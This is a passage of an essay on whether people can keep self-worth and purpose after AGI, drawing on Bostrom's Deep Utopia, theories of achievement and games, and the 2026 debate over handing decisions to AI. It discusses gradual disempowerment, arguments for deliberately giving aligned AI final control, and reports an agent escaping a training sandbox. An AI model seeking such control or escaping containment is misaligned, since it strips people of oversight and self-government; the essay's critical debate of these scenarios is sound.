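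People may also come to need one another less for companionship. *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* argues that AIs will eventually make better friends and partners than people do, because developers can train them to be patient, funny and kind. The essay asks readers to imagine learning that their closest friend had always been a robot, and suggests that most would still care about the friend. That is probably right. But one reader objected that even an AI friend's independence would be designed to please, and such a friend gives up nothing to spend an evening with someone. It could accept a person completely without needing her. That might be enough for her self-esteem if self-esteem depends on being accepted, but hardly if it depends on mattering to someone, unless the AI really did depend on her.

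The philosopher Valerie Tiberius says in the Center for Practical Wisdom's *Wisdom in the News* that friendships don't have to be ideal to be valuable, and that companion chatbots can be fun, give good advice and help some people practise conversation. But she thinks a world in which chatbots replaced human relationships would be a dystopia.

*AI friends too cheap to meter* cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, not counting those who used AI only as a tool. In experiments published the same year, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos.

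Longer use looks less encouraging. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who chose to use it more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But because participants chose how much to use it, loneliness may have led them to chat more.

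All these studies measured people who use chatbots. If the worry about interdependence is right, much of the harm falls on people like the brother-in-law, whom others no longer ask for help, and a study of satisfied chatbot users would miss that harm.

### Caring as a skill

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned of "human enfeeblement", in which people forget how to run their own civilisation and become passengers on a cruise ship that machines operate. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks people could also lose their capacity to care, which would be worse. Rousse uses "care" to mean finding that things matter and getting involved with them. This is broader than affection and isn't always good, since drug cartels also care about their business. On this view, care consists of skills that people keep only by practising them,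 and AI can take away chances to practise.

| Skill | AI that would weaken it | AI that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Being struck by something one hadn't planned for | Offers a menu of options chosen in advance, as dating apps do | Leaves room for chance and for things that don't fit the plan |
| Putting a vague concern into words | Writes the user's messages and arguments | Helps users find their own words |
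| Committing oneself without guarantees | Always recommends the "best" option | Explains what is at stake and leaves the uncertainty in place |
| Making requests and promises, and repairing broken ones | Arranges everything between people on their behalf | Helps people deal with one another directly |

Suppose the mother of the translator's oldest friend dies. The kind of assistant Rousse criticises would write a graceful condolence letter in two seconds. A better one might ask the translator what she remembers about the mother, and perhaps whether she has thought of visiting her friend. This would take longer and might annoy her, but it would make her think about her friend.

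Rousse offers no data for this argument, and the nearest evidence is only partly relevant. Programmers who let an assistant write their code learned less than those who asked it to explain things, which fits the idea that help can either replace practice or support it. But learning a software library is very different from loving someone. There are also counterexamples. Saint-Simon presumably had servants for most practical things, yet he still cared about other people, though mostly about their rank. Parents didn't lose interest in their children when they got washing machines. AI that handles tasks like booking the dentist may also leave people more time for each other.

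The case is stronger for tasks in which the effort is part of what one person gives another, such as an apology, which means much less if someone else wrote it. Rousse distinguishes catering to people from caring for them. A company that judges its product by whether users got what they asked for is catering to them, and would always prefer the two-second letter. To care for them, it would have to measure something else, such as whether they saw more of their friends over the following year.

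An assistant could also tell the woman how to fix her boiler and mention that her brother-in-law had the same trouble last winter. This feature would cost almost nothing to build. If she then called him and he learned that the software had suggested it, he might enjoy the call less, just as people find a kind message less comforting once they know AI helped write it.

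## What could people take pride in if nothing they did were needed?

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) assumes that people have built superintelligence safely and used it well. He calls the result a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose. Nobody would have a practical reason to ring even the brother-in-law who understands boilers. Most of the book consists of imaginary lectures by an older Bostrom, who tries out many ideas and doesn't commit himself to all of them.

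Bostrom starts with shallow redundancy, in which production no longer requires human labour, and he thinks people could cope with it fairly well. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes Bostrom's answer as a "leisure culture" that would teach people to enjoy and get good at things like conversation, sport, art and the appreciation of nature. Bostrom also argues, according to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, that although we usually think of unemployment as failure, retirement and the absence of child labour are unemployment too, and hardly anyone wants to end either.

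The evidence on pensioners supports this argument, at least for people who have already had a working life. Children are a weaker comparison, because they expect other people to need them when they grow up.

### Why even exercise and study could lose their point

A woman without a job can still run to keep fit, learn Italian and bring up her daughter. Under deep redundancy, she would lose the practical reasons for doing these things as well. Tiny machines could condition her body while she slept, and AI could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking Italian.

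Bostrom's argument relies on people having mixed motives. As Arena Magazine explains in its review, many activities that we call valuable in themselves are also a means to something else. A runner may say she loves running, but she also loves what it does for her heart and waistline. If a pill gave her the same benefits, she would have to love running itself a great deal to go out in the rain. Once a shortcut leads to the same result, the long way takes more effort for no extra benefit, unless the effort was part of what she wanted.

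Raising children is the hardest case. In a passage that The Independent quotes, Bostrom imagines an AI that is a perfect substitute for a parent, so that you would be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". A mother who kept parenting because it made her feel worthwhile would be slightly harming her daughter for the sake of her own self-worth.

But Bostrom doesn't think parents would become pointless. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he calls relationships one of the more plausible places where purpose could survive. Even if a robot replaced a father so perfectly that the child never noticed, a valuable relationship would end, and the child would be wrong about who was looking after them. This is a stronger reason for a father to stay in his child's life than to keep doing any particular task himself. He could let a machine diagnose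 an ear infection and still sit with the child.

Much of this may be a long way off. Bostrom explains that to install a skill, a machine would have to read perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging other memories or altering the person's character. He considers this a task for a mature superintelligence. Until then, the best way to learn is still to read, think and talk. So people could live with shallow redundancy for years and still have to study if they wanted to speak Italian.

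Hammerton suspects that many readers will find the deeper problem a low priority for this reason. Bostrom replies that extreme conditions work like a "philosophical particle accelerator", breaking our values into their parts so that we can study them. This is the better reason to take deep redundancy seriously now, because people who lose only their jobs will also have to work out which parts of their old lives they valued for their own sake.

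### Learning the piano when the skill could be installed

Suppose the translator, at 55, wants to play Schubert's last piano sonata. If she practises for an hour a day, it will take her ten years. She could instead have the skill installed tonight and play the sonata tomorrow morning.

Most of her reasons for practising disappear. If she wants to hear the Schubert sonata in her own living room, or to feel it under her fingers, installing the skill lets her do both ten years sooner. If she hopes practice will make her more patient, the machine could presumably install patience too. She may just enjoy practising, which is a good reason to do it. But that doesn't make practising better than anything else she enjoys, and in Bostrom's utopia she could have more intense enjoyment without a piano.

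Her one remaining reason is that she wants to have learned the sonata herself. No machine can give her this, though it could give her a false memory of ten years' practice. Her goal includes the method of reaching it, so there can be no shortcut. Bostrom uses the term "artificial purpose" for goals that people adopt, or that AI designs for them, to have something to strive for.

This shows that her effort makes sense given her goal, but not that the goal is worth having. A man who wants to count every blade of grass on his lawn himself also has a goal that nobody else can reach for him.

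Bostrom also argues that life in deep utopia could contain intense pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake, artificial purposes, and purposes that come from other people's wishes or from tradition. The table applies each of these answers to the translator, but the judgements about self-worth are not Bostrom's.

| Answer | What the translator might do | What it gives her |
|---|---|---|
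| Pleasure | Feel the joy of a perfect performance without playing | Enjoyment |
| Rich experience | Hear more in Schubert than any critic can today | Mostly enjoyment |
| Activity for its own sake | Play with an installed skill because she likes playing | Enjoyment |
| Artificial purpose | Learn the sonata by practising | Self-worth, if overcoming the difficulty is worth something |
| Other people's wishes | Play at the wedding of a friend who wants her and not a machine | Self-worth, because she matters to someone |
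| Tradition | Play her late father's favourite piece every year on his birthday | Self-worth, if she thinks she owes it to him |

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, arranges a similar list by how strict people are about what counts as cheating. He reports that Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss pure pleasure, because the drugs we know are a poor guide to it. Someone could walk through the woods at sunrise feeling the joy of a first child's birth and Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity. A machine could also make the experience feel deeply meaningful, and presumably make people feel proud of themselves. But, like a pill for self-esteem, it couldn't give them anything to be proud of.

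Bostrom also defends milder pleasures. The 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. This eases the worry about boredom, but drinking tea doesn't give people a reason to be proud of themselves.

### Purposes that come from other people

Bostrom offers an odd solution for people who insist on making a difference to others, though Alexander finds it a bit gimmicky. One person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so the climb prevents real sadness. But the climber knows the sadness exists only to give her something to do. The friend who wants the translator at her wedding isn't trying to keep the translator occupied, so the friend's wish is a much better reason for the translator to feel valued.

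Wishes like the friend's can't be produced on demand, and some people would have more of them to fulfil than others. Someone with a large family and old friends would have many, while someone who had known people only through work might have none.

Almost everyone could take pride in keeping a tradition. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur for somebody else, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfil her hope that they would remember her. Alexander doubts that religion would survive in a recognisable form, because a superintelligence might establish which religion, if any, is true. If one proved true, going to church could become as routine as paying taxes. Remembering a grandmother doesn't depend on whether any religion is true, but it fills only a few hours a year.

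Alexander is much keener on zones where utopia is suspended, an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could really die, so climbers roped together would rely on each other completely, and each could be proud of having deserved that trust. But the danger would be as artificial as the pledge to be sad, and a mistake could do much more harm. Alexander wonders what should happen if someone in the crevasse changes her mind and calls for help.

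### Does a difficulty count if people could avoid it?

The translator's best reason to take pride in her sonata may be that learning it is an achievement. The philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that someone carries out competently and that ends in a product. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that the product may be worthless. Crossing a finishing line does nobody any good, but Paula Radcliffe's record-breaking marathon was a great achievement. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. Competence matters because someone who is completely confused can work very hard and succeed by accident. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise the will and reason, two characteristically human capacities.

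On this account the translator can be proud, because the option of installing the skill doesn't make practising any easier, just as helicopters don't make Everest easier to climb. But if difficulty is valuable, washing clothes with a washboard seems to be an achievement too. Bradford accepts this and says people usually have better achievements to pursue, such as a career or a family. She also points out that people already bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better. Her first reply is weaker in Bostrom's world, where people no longer have careers to pursue instead.

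Many people choose difficulties they could avoid. Levenstrong (2026), in *After Automation, Meaning Shines Brighter*, notes that fewer than a thousand people completed the Camino de Santiago, a pilgrimage route across northern Spain, in 1985. In 2025 several hundred thousand walked it, and most of them flew to the start. He thinks walking became more meaningful once people could choose not to do it. He may be right, but most pilgrims go home to jobs and families after a few weeks, so the Camino doesn't show what life would be like if everything were optional.

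A harder case for Bradford is a writer who injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, before starting an essay. Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, argues that if the writer still works as competently as usual, Bradford has to say that the pain makes the essay a greater achievement. Dunkle thinks it plainly doesn't. He measures difficulty by the effort the task would take an average person who does that kind of thing, not by how hard it felt. Since other writers don't inject themselves, the pain adds nothing. His account also credits a violinist who plays a very hard piece with ease, while on Bradford's account that effortless performance has no value as an achievement.

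Dunkle's account is less favourable to the translator. He compares people only with other people, so a machine that plays better than she does wouldn't diminish her achievement. But if nearly every pianist had the skill installed, the average pianist could play Schubert with almost no effort, and her 3,650 hours might count for as little as the chilli. She could reply that learning by practice is a separate activity, just as walking to Santiago is separate from driving there. Dunkle gives her some support, because he says the arbitrary rules of baseball make a good hit an achievement. But on his view, finding other people who follow the same rule would help her a lot, so she might do better to join a club of pianists who learn by practising.

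*Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) suggests a better way to distinguish practising from the chilli. Hirji borrows Virginia Woolf's example of two equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England, William and his sister Judith. William struggles to get his lines right. Judith struggles to find time between chores and to convince herself that a woman should be writing at all. Even if they make the same effort, his difficulty is part of writing poetry, while much of hers comes from things that keep her from writing it. Hirji thinks that an achievement must test the limits of a valuable human capacity, and that overcoming obstacles like Judith's doesn't fully exercise her talent as a poet.

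So it matters more whether overcoming a difficulty exercises the skill people care about than whether they could have avoided it. Practising a hard passage slowly until it is right exercises musical skill, but enduring an injection doesn't. Hirji also thinks the quality of the product matters in creative work, so the translator would have to play the sonata reasonably well, though not necessarily as well as a machine.

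This lets people take pride in skill, but not in being first. The philosopher Harvey Lederman writes in Life & Letters (2026) that he grew up believing that making a discovery was one way to live well. He loved the polar explorers but thought of them as the last of their kind. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dog sleds. Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later, after abandoning his motor sledges and hauling his supplies by hand. Bradford could say that Scott's journey was the greater achievement because it was harder, but Scott was devastated when he saw Amundsen's flag. If AI makes all the discoveries, mathematicians who wanted to be first will always be in Scott's position.

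People would also lose their usefulness. Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation leaves workers with "achievement gaps". A doctor who merely passes on a machine's correct diagnosis has helped the patient but can't take much credit for it. She could work through old diagnostic puzzles in the evening, which would be difficult but wouldn't help any patients.

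### A life of games

The doctor's puzzles are games, at least by the definition in Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic philosophical dialogue about the insect in Aesop's fable. Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, explains its three parts:

- A game has a goal that makes sense outside the game, such as getting a ball into a hole.
- Its rules forbid the most efficient way of reaching the goal, such as carrying the ball there and dropping it in.
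- The players accept the rules because they want the challenge that the rules create.

Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". This makes mountaineering a game but excludes ring-a-ring o' roses, which his character the Grasshopper considers a kind of dance. Learning the piano isn't normally a game, because practice is the only way to do it. It would become one if someone could have the skill installed but chose to learn by practice instead.

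Suits imagined a utopia where people could have anything without effort, including complete knowledge of the universe. He thought they would eventually go back to carpentry and bricklaying for the challenge. Building houses they didn't need would be a game, and he thought the ideal life would consist of such games.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that we should hasten its end, though he thinks automation outside work threatens people's well-being. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects a "Cyborg Utopia", partly because it would make people too dependent on technology and would still require them to work. For life after work, he prefers a "Virtual Utopia" devoted to games.

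He had made an early version of the argument in an article for IEET, a technology think tank. If machines cure diseases and make discoveries, people become passive recipients of the benefits, but they can still achieve things in games. He added that curing diseases makes sense as a purpose only in a world that has diseases. Nobody should want cancer back so that doctors can feel useful, but a doctor can be delighted that cancer is gone and still have one less reason to be proud of herself.

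Hurka agrees that games offer real achievement, and that enjoyment alone wouldn't explain why people feel proud of how they played. But he thinks success in a game deserves less admiration than an equally difficult success that does great good, such as a medical discovery. This is a good reason to rank games lower, but not to dismiss them. Few people have ever based their self-worth on a medical discovery, and a village chess champion may have as much to be proud of as many people do in their jobs.

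A more serious objection is that games are too trivial to fill a life. Deborah Vossen, a scholar of Suits, has examined the fear that a life of nothing but games would end in "oblivion or delusion", according to Research Outreach. The fear comes from Suits's own book. Near the end, the Grasshopper has a vision of people in utopia who decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only playing. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than the ones computers make and that solved scientific problems need solving again. Eventually they ban the computers and forget that they were ever playing.

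The vision is a warning about what people might tell themselves to keep their pride. A carpenter who is proud because he thinks his houses save people from freezing has no grounds for that pride if they don't, but he can be proud of how well his joints fit without deceiving himself. Games can therefore support appraisal self-respect without delusion, as long as people can take pride in skill and persistence without also needing to be useful. That kind of pride wasn't enough for Lee Sedol in Go, and it may not be enough for many other people.

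Two other objections concern whether people in utopia would have games worth playing. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher discusses Christopher Yorke's argument that Suits's utopia is unintelligible. Suits promised that people there would play magnificent games but said very little about them, so it is hard to know whether we should want that life.

Alexander doubts that even familiar sports would survive. Success in weightlifting depends mostly on genes and training, and if scientists fully understood both, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would be able to lift in two years. This would spoil the contest for spectators, and perhaps for her. But she would still have to do the two years of training, so she would still have grounds for pride even if the contest were no longer enjoyable.

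### Something worth loving

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2007) gives a reason to be choosy about games. She argues that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to love something, it has to be worth loving, and she has to engage with it actively. Loving crosswords and having the leisure to do them all day doesn't by itself make someone's life meaningful. A crossword is a game on Suits's definition, since the solver refuses to look up the answers. If Wolf is right, the people in Danaher's utopia could love what they do every day and still lack meaning.

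People can disagree about what is worth loving, and Wolf doesn't provide a list, but she doesn't require anyone to be useful. People can also engage with something valuable by honouring or protecting it, and her examples include gardening and playing the cello. The translator who practises Schubert is honouring music that deserves it, even though a machine plays it better. The same would be true of a mathematician who works through a beautiful old proof. So people in a world without needs might do better to choose difficult activities whose material is worth their attention, and to treat crosswords as a way to pass the time.

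Another of Wolf's examples is more vulnerable to automation. She describes staying up all night, out of love for her daughter, to sew a butterfly costume whose wings will stand out at a good angle. In Bostrom's world a machine could make better wings in a minute, and if only the daughter's good mattered, Wolf should let it. She would still have a reason to sew them herself only if her daughter cared who had made them, as many daughters would at least at some ages, or if making them was part of their relationship.

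Bostrom would set a lower standard than Wolf. According to Hammerton, Bostrom considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom admits that nobody could meet this condition if human effort were entirely redundant. But people could still be virtuous, and could love and appreciate the good things around them better than we can now. He asks why this shouldn't be enough.

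Wolf would answer that it is too passive. But Bostrom has a point about self-worth, because a woman who is generous and fair has grounds for appraisal self-respect even if she never produces anything. People would have fewer chances to show some virtues, since it is hard to be brave where nothing is dangerous. But they could still be unkind to one another, so they would still deserve credit for being kind.

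### Would new meanings replace the old ones?

In the essay *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, David Chapman (2026) thinks the worry is exaggerated. He argues that work is meaningful only for a minority. Many people like the company at work but find the work itself tiresome, and he thinks a much improved version of village life could give them the company without the tedium. He also points out that people lose meanings all the time. A love affair that once seemed momentous stops mattering, and most people have forgotten the public quarrels that absorbed them a few years ago. New meanings always replace the old ones, and he thinks life after superintelligence might even be far more meaningful. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) describes a similar reply as common, namely that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities.

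Chapman is probably right that people would find new things to care about, but this doesn't show that the new things would be as good as the ones they replace. A priest who loses his faith and takes up golf may still have lost a lot. Hammerton's main criticism of Bostrom therefore applies to Chapman too. Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for a lack of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other, so readers can't tell whether the exchange is a good one.

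Past replacements also happened in a world where people needed one another. Someone who got over a love affair usually still had patients to treat or children to feed. Deep redundancy would weaken many sources of purpose at once, and we can't tell from Chapman's examples how people would respond to that.

He may also be right that most jobs are meaningless in themselves, but people can get self-worth from a meaningless job. The job in the Rohingya camps was extremely dull, and it still raised the men's opinion of themselves. In Chapman's village they would have company, but it is less clear what would replace the wages they brought home.

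Bayesian Investor's review goes further than Chapman. It criticizes Bostrom as too attached to purpose, and treats his brief remark that some Eastern cultures discourage this attachment as his best argument. Somebody who no longer asks what she is good for can't be hurt by the lack of an answer. She would not need appraisal self-respect, and her recognition self-respect never depended on having a purpose. But few people can stop wanting a purpose just by deciding to. Monks spend years learning to do it, which would make it an achievement on Bradford's account, at least until a machine could also give people this ability directly.

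## Can people keep their self-respect if AI makes the decisions?

In Bostrom's utopia, the translator can decide whether to practise Schubert or have the skill installed overnight. But somebody has to decide whether installing skills is legal, who gets the land by the sea, and what the other machines should work on. People can run their own lives without having any part in decisions like these, as the subject of a kindly king might if she can choose her job, friends and religion. A woman may also have a vote but little control over her own life, because her husband decides when she can leave the house.

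Daly (2026) gives a milder example of the first case in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*. Daly was free to choose which news stories to read, but didn't know why an algorithm had offered those stories and not others.

Control over one's own life and a say in where society goes probably affect self-worth in different ways. The first is close to what Deci and Ryan call autonomy, which psychologists have studied in experiments. The second has more to do with recognition self-respect, because someone nobody ever consults may conclude that she doesn't count.

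### How people could lose influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, buying and complaining. Institutions also depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, an army needs soldiers, and a film studio needs writers and an audience, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content.

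AI makes governments less dependent on human workers, and people's ability to steer governments by voting may then weaken too. Today, a president who ignores an election result needs soldiers who will face down the crowd and officials who will keep paying pensions. If machines do both jobs, everyone may still have a vote, but the president has less to fear from ignoring the result.

The changes also reinforce one another. Companies replace workers because their competitors do. As wages shrink, governments rely on taxes from AI, which is the start of the intelligence curse. The companies that own the AI can spend more on lobbying, and AI writes more of the news and entertainment that shapes voters' opinions. This can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, if one mayor lets AI plan the bus routes and the service improves, the next mayor may let it plan the budget.

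Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes how AI could have the opposite effect. Citizens could ask an AI agent whether the evidence supports a politician's claim and whether it matches what the politician said five years ago. Few people have the time or expertise to check this themselves, so politicians can get away with bad arguments. Page also sketches a bad scenario resembling Orwell's *1984*. The good scenario is quite plausible for the next few years. But catching a politician in a lie helps only if the politician can lose something by it, and according to Kulveit, people would gradually lose the ability to ensure this.

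### Did most people ever have much influence?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge replied in November 2025 that gradual disempowerment describes how almost everyone already lives. If a typical worker left her job, somebody similar would take it. She can't change prices by shopping or the government by voting, and she had no say in whether smartphones spread. Yet she is reasonably happy and finds meaning in her family and hobbies. Millidge agrees that losing control would be very bad for humanity as a whole, but he doubts that most individuals would notice much difference if machines replaced the distant people who run things now.

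His argument assumes that people would still get a share of what the machines produce. He suggests that AIs might respect existing property because they need rules for dealing with one another, and that supporting humans would cost an enormously rich civilisation almost nothing. But he concedes that a single dominant AI would have no incentive to give people anything unless its makers had aligned it successfully.

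Millidge is right about individuals, but they benefit from influence they have only as a group. If a million people vote and the government wins by 51% to 49%, no single vote decided the result. But the government would have lost if 10,001 of its supporters had switched sides, so it has a reason to keep people like them content. The typical worker has good hospitals partly because of this, even though the result would have been the same if she had stayed at home on election day. She would lose that protection if the whole group lost its influence.

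People also have more influence over local decisions than Millidge's examples suggest. Daly mentions teachers deciding whether an AI tool belongs in the classroom, and residents who would live beside a proposed data centre. Twenty determined residents can sometimes block a building. People may get more self-worth from this influence than from voting in national elections, and an AI that planned the whole region could take it away without changing anyone's right to vote.

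Studies disagree on whether having a political voice makes people happier. In a 2000 study based on interviews with over 6,000 people in Switzerland, the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that residents were happier in cantons where citizens could more easily force a referendum. Foreigners, who couldn't vote, benefited less, which suggests that taking part mattered as well as the policies that resulted. But David Dorn and colleagues, using later data, found no robust link once they allowed for cultural differences between cantons. Millidge may be right that people can be quite happy without much of a voice, though neither study measured self-respect.

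### Choosing a plant and a film night

The evidence that people benefit from control over their daily lives is better known, but some of it is weaker than its reputation suggests. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin published an experiment with 91 residents of a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, the manager gave a talk about how much residents could decide for themselves, and they could choose a plant to look after and which of two evenings to watch a film. On another floor, he stressed how well the staff would care for them. Those residents also got a plant and a film, but the nurses watered the plants and the staff chose the evening.

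Three weeks later, nurses who didn't know the purpose of the study rated 93% of the residents they assessed on the first floor as improved, compared with 21% on the second. The residents with more choice also said they felt happier and more active. These differences are very large for a talk, a plant and a film. But the researchers assigned whole floors to each treatment, so they were in effect comparing only two groups, and a more cheerful nurse on one floor could have produced some of the gap.

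The most famous result came from a follow-up after 18 months. Seven of the 47 residents in the first group had died, against 13 of the 44 in the second. Rodin and Langer first reported this difference as clearly significant, but in 1978 they published a correction of a statistical mistake. If the choices had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven. The result is suggestive at best, and doesn't establish that making choices, such as picking a film night, helps people live longer.

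In a similar experiment, also from 1976, Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Residents who chose when the visits happened, or knew in advance, did better than those whose visitors turned up unannounced. The visits stopped when the study ended, and Schulz and Barbara Hanusa later found that the residents who had done best had declined the most. The study had only 40 residents, but the finding is a reason to worry about giving people control and then taking it back.

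Langer and Rodin's nursing home study gives Millidge some support, because residents improved without any say over the budget or the choice of manager. If small choices matter this much, AI might do little damage to people's wellbeing as long as it leaves them to arrange their own days, but it could do a lot of damage by arranging their days for them, however kindly. Neither experiment tested what happens when people lose their say over the institution itself.

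### The case for handing over on purpose

In a handover, people would deliberately give AI the final say, whereas gradual disempowerment would happen without anyone choosing it. Handover became publicly disputed in the autumn of 2026, and Scott Alexander defended it that October in his essay *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best.

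Alexander discusses five versions, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude (after Anthropic's AI), Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Most of the names suggest limits. A president holds an office, and members of a parliament can disagree. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. Kemalism was the programme of Atatürk, who modernised Turkey from above, and the Turkish army later removed several governments in its name. The God version has no such limits. Once people were satisfied that the AI was fully aligned, they would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

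He argues that government is a service, which people may automate as they have automated other services. The argument is stronger than it sounds, because few people want to draft pension rules and nearly everyone already leaves that work to politicians and officials they have never met. If an AI drafted better rules, insisting on human ones would make pensioners poorer for the sake of a principle that most of them rarely think about.

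But governments also decide what to aim for. The translator could let a machine work out the cheapest way to heat her flat and still not want it to decide whether she should marry. People may feel the same about whether their country should admit more immigrants or allow skills to be installed in children. Part of the goal is for people to decide such things together, just as the translator's goal is to learn the sonata herself, and no machine could do that for them.

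Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects for roughly this reason. She writes that even a good outcome leaves people well cared for in a civilisation they no longer direct, and she can't see what democracy would mean there or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Someone building AI at a large company told her he would prefer a different outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that some version of this view is held by 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies and by a larger share of people in core roles inside them. She had been in San Francisco for only a few weeks, so the estimate is little more than an impression.

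In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) refuses consent, arguing that nobody has a single coherent will that a machine could carry out, because each person, like each society, is a coalition of conflicting wills. Any permanent settlement of those conflicts would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. Democracies create losers too, but the losers can try again at the next election. This objection is strongest against the version Alexander calls God and weaker against a night watchman that leaves most political disputes for people to settle.

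### Is handover inevitable?

Dean Ball, who leads "strategic futures" at OpenAI, thinks much of the AI industry has accepted a handover to AI without liking it. He calls this the silent consensus. In a Harvard lecture in October, he said people in the industry agree only because they share an intuition that it will happen anyway, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In November he published a version of the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, which he presented as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's.

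Ball points out that if believers in the consensus had heard today's AI described five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much more unemployment than there is. That is a fair point about their forecasting, and it fits Narayanan's view that adoption is slow, but it is weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do everything a company director can. A company whose directors need a week to read a report will struggle to compete with one whose AI decides in a minute. Ball admits he could be wrong, and says that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human-run ones, we may have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism.

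On 30 November, OpenAI proposed instead to limit how intelligent AI becomes compared with people. *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues that people's control over the future is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. It also argues that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. This contradicts Alexander's view that alignment would be enough.

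In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) describes two principles in the proposal. First, AI companies would agree on shared limits, which could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Second, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

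To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the probabilities for four words were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product would be 1/256 and the perplexity would be 4. On average, the model would be as uncertain as if it were picking from four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

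Perplexity is useful for comparing models on the same text, but odd for comparing them with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than humans did. By that standard, AI passed us years ago, when it still couldn't reliably plan a holiday. A model can also become much more powerful without its perplexity improving, for example if its developer gives it tools or runs thousands of copies as a team. Any limit based on perplexity would need other tests alongside it.

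The proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check that companies obey, or include a penalty if they don't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated system for training. But a company can restart whenever it likes. Plan A contains a much firmer version of the idea, in which governments hold AI at the level of top human experts for years and send inspectors to check.

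### Amodei's denial and the missing alternative

In late November the news site Axios reported that rival executives were attacking a view it described as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei publicly denied that he or Anthropic favours handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replies that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh lists Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, among those who expect a "handoff". Parekh also notes that Amodei once named the Culture, a civilisation run by benevolent AI in Iain M. Banks's novels, as the closest picture of a good future.

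In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, and he doubts that the company had fully approved it or that the words were Amodei's. He also calls the accusation in Axios uncharitable, because everyone who uses an AI agent lets it make some decisions.

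Amodei's liking for a novel is weak evidence that he expects or wants people to hand decisions over to AI, and he could expect a handover without wanting one. His wishes may also matter less than what his company and its rivals build, because someone can sincerely oppose a handover and still create machines that make it very hard to avoid.

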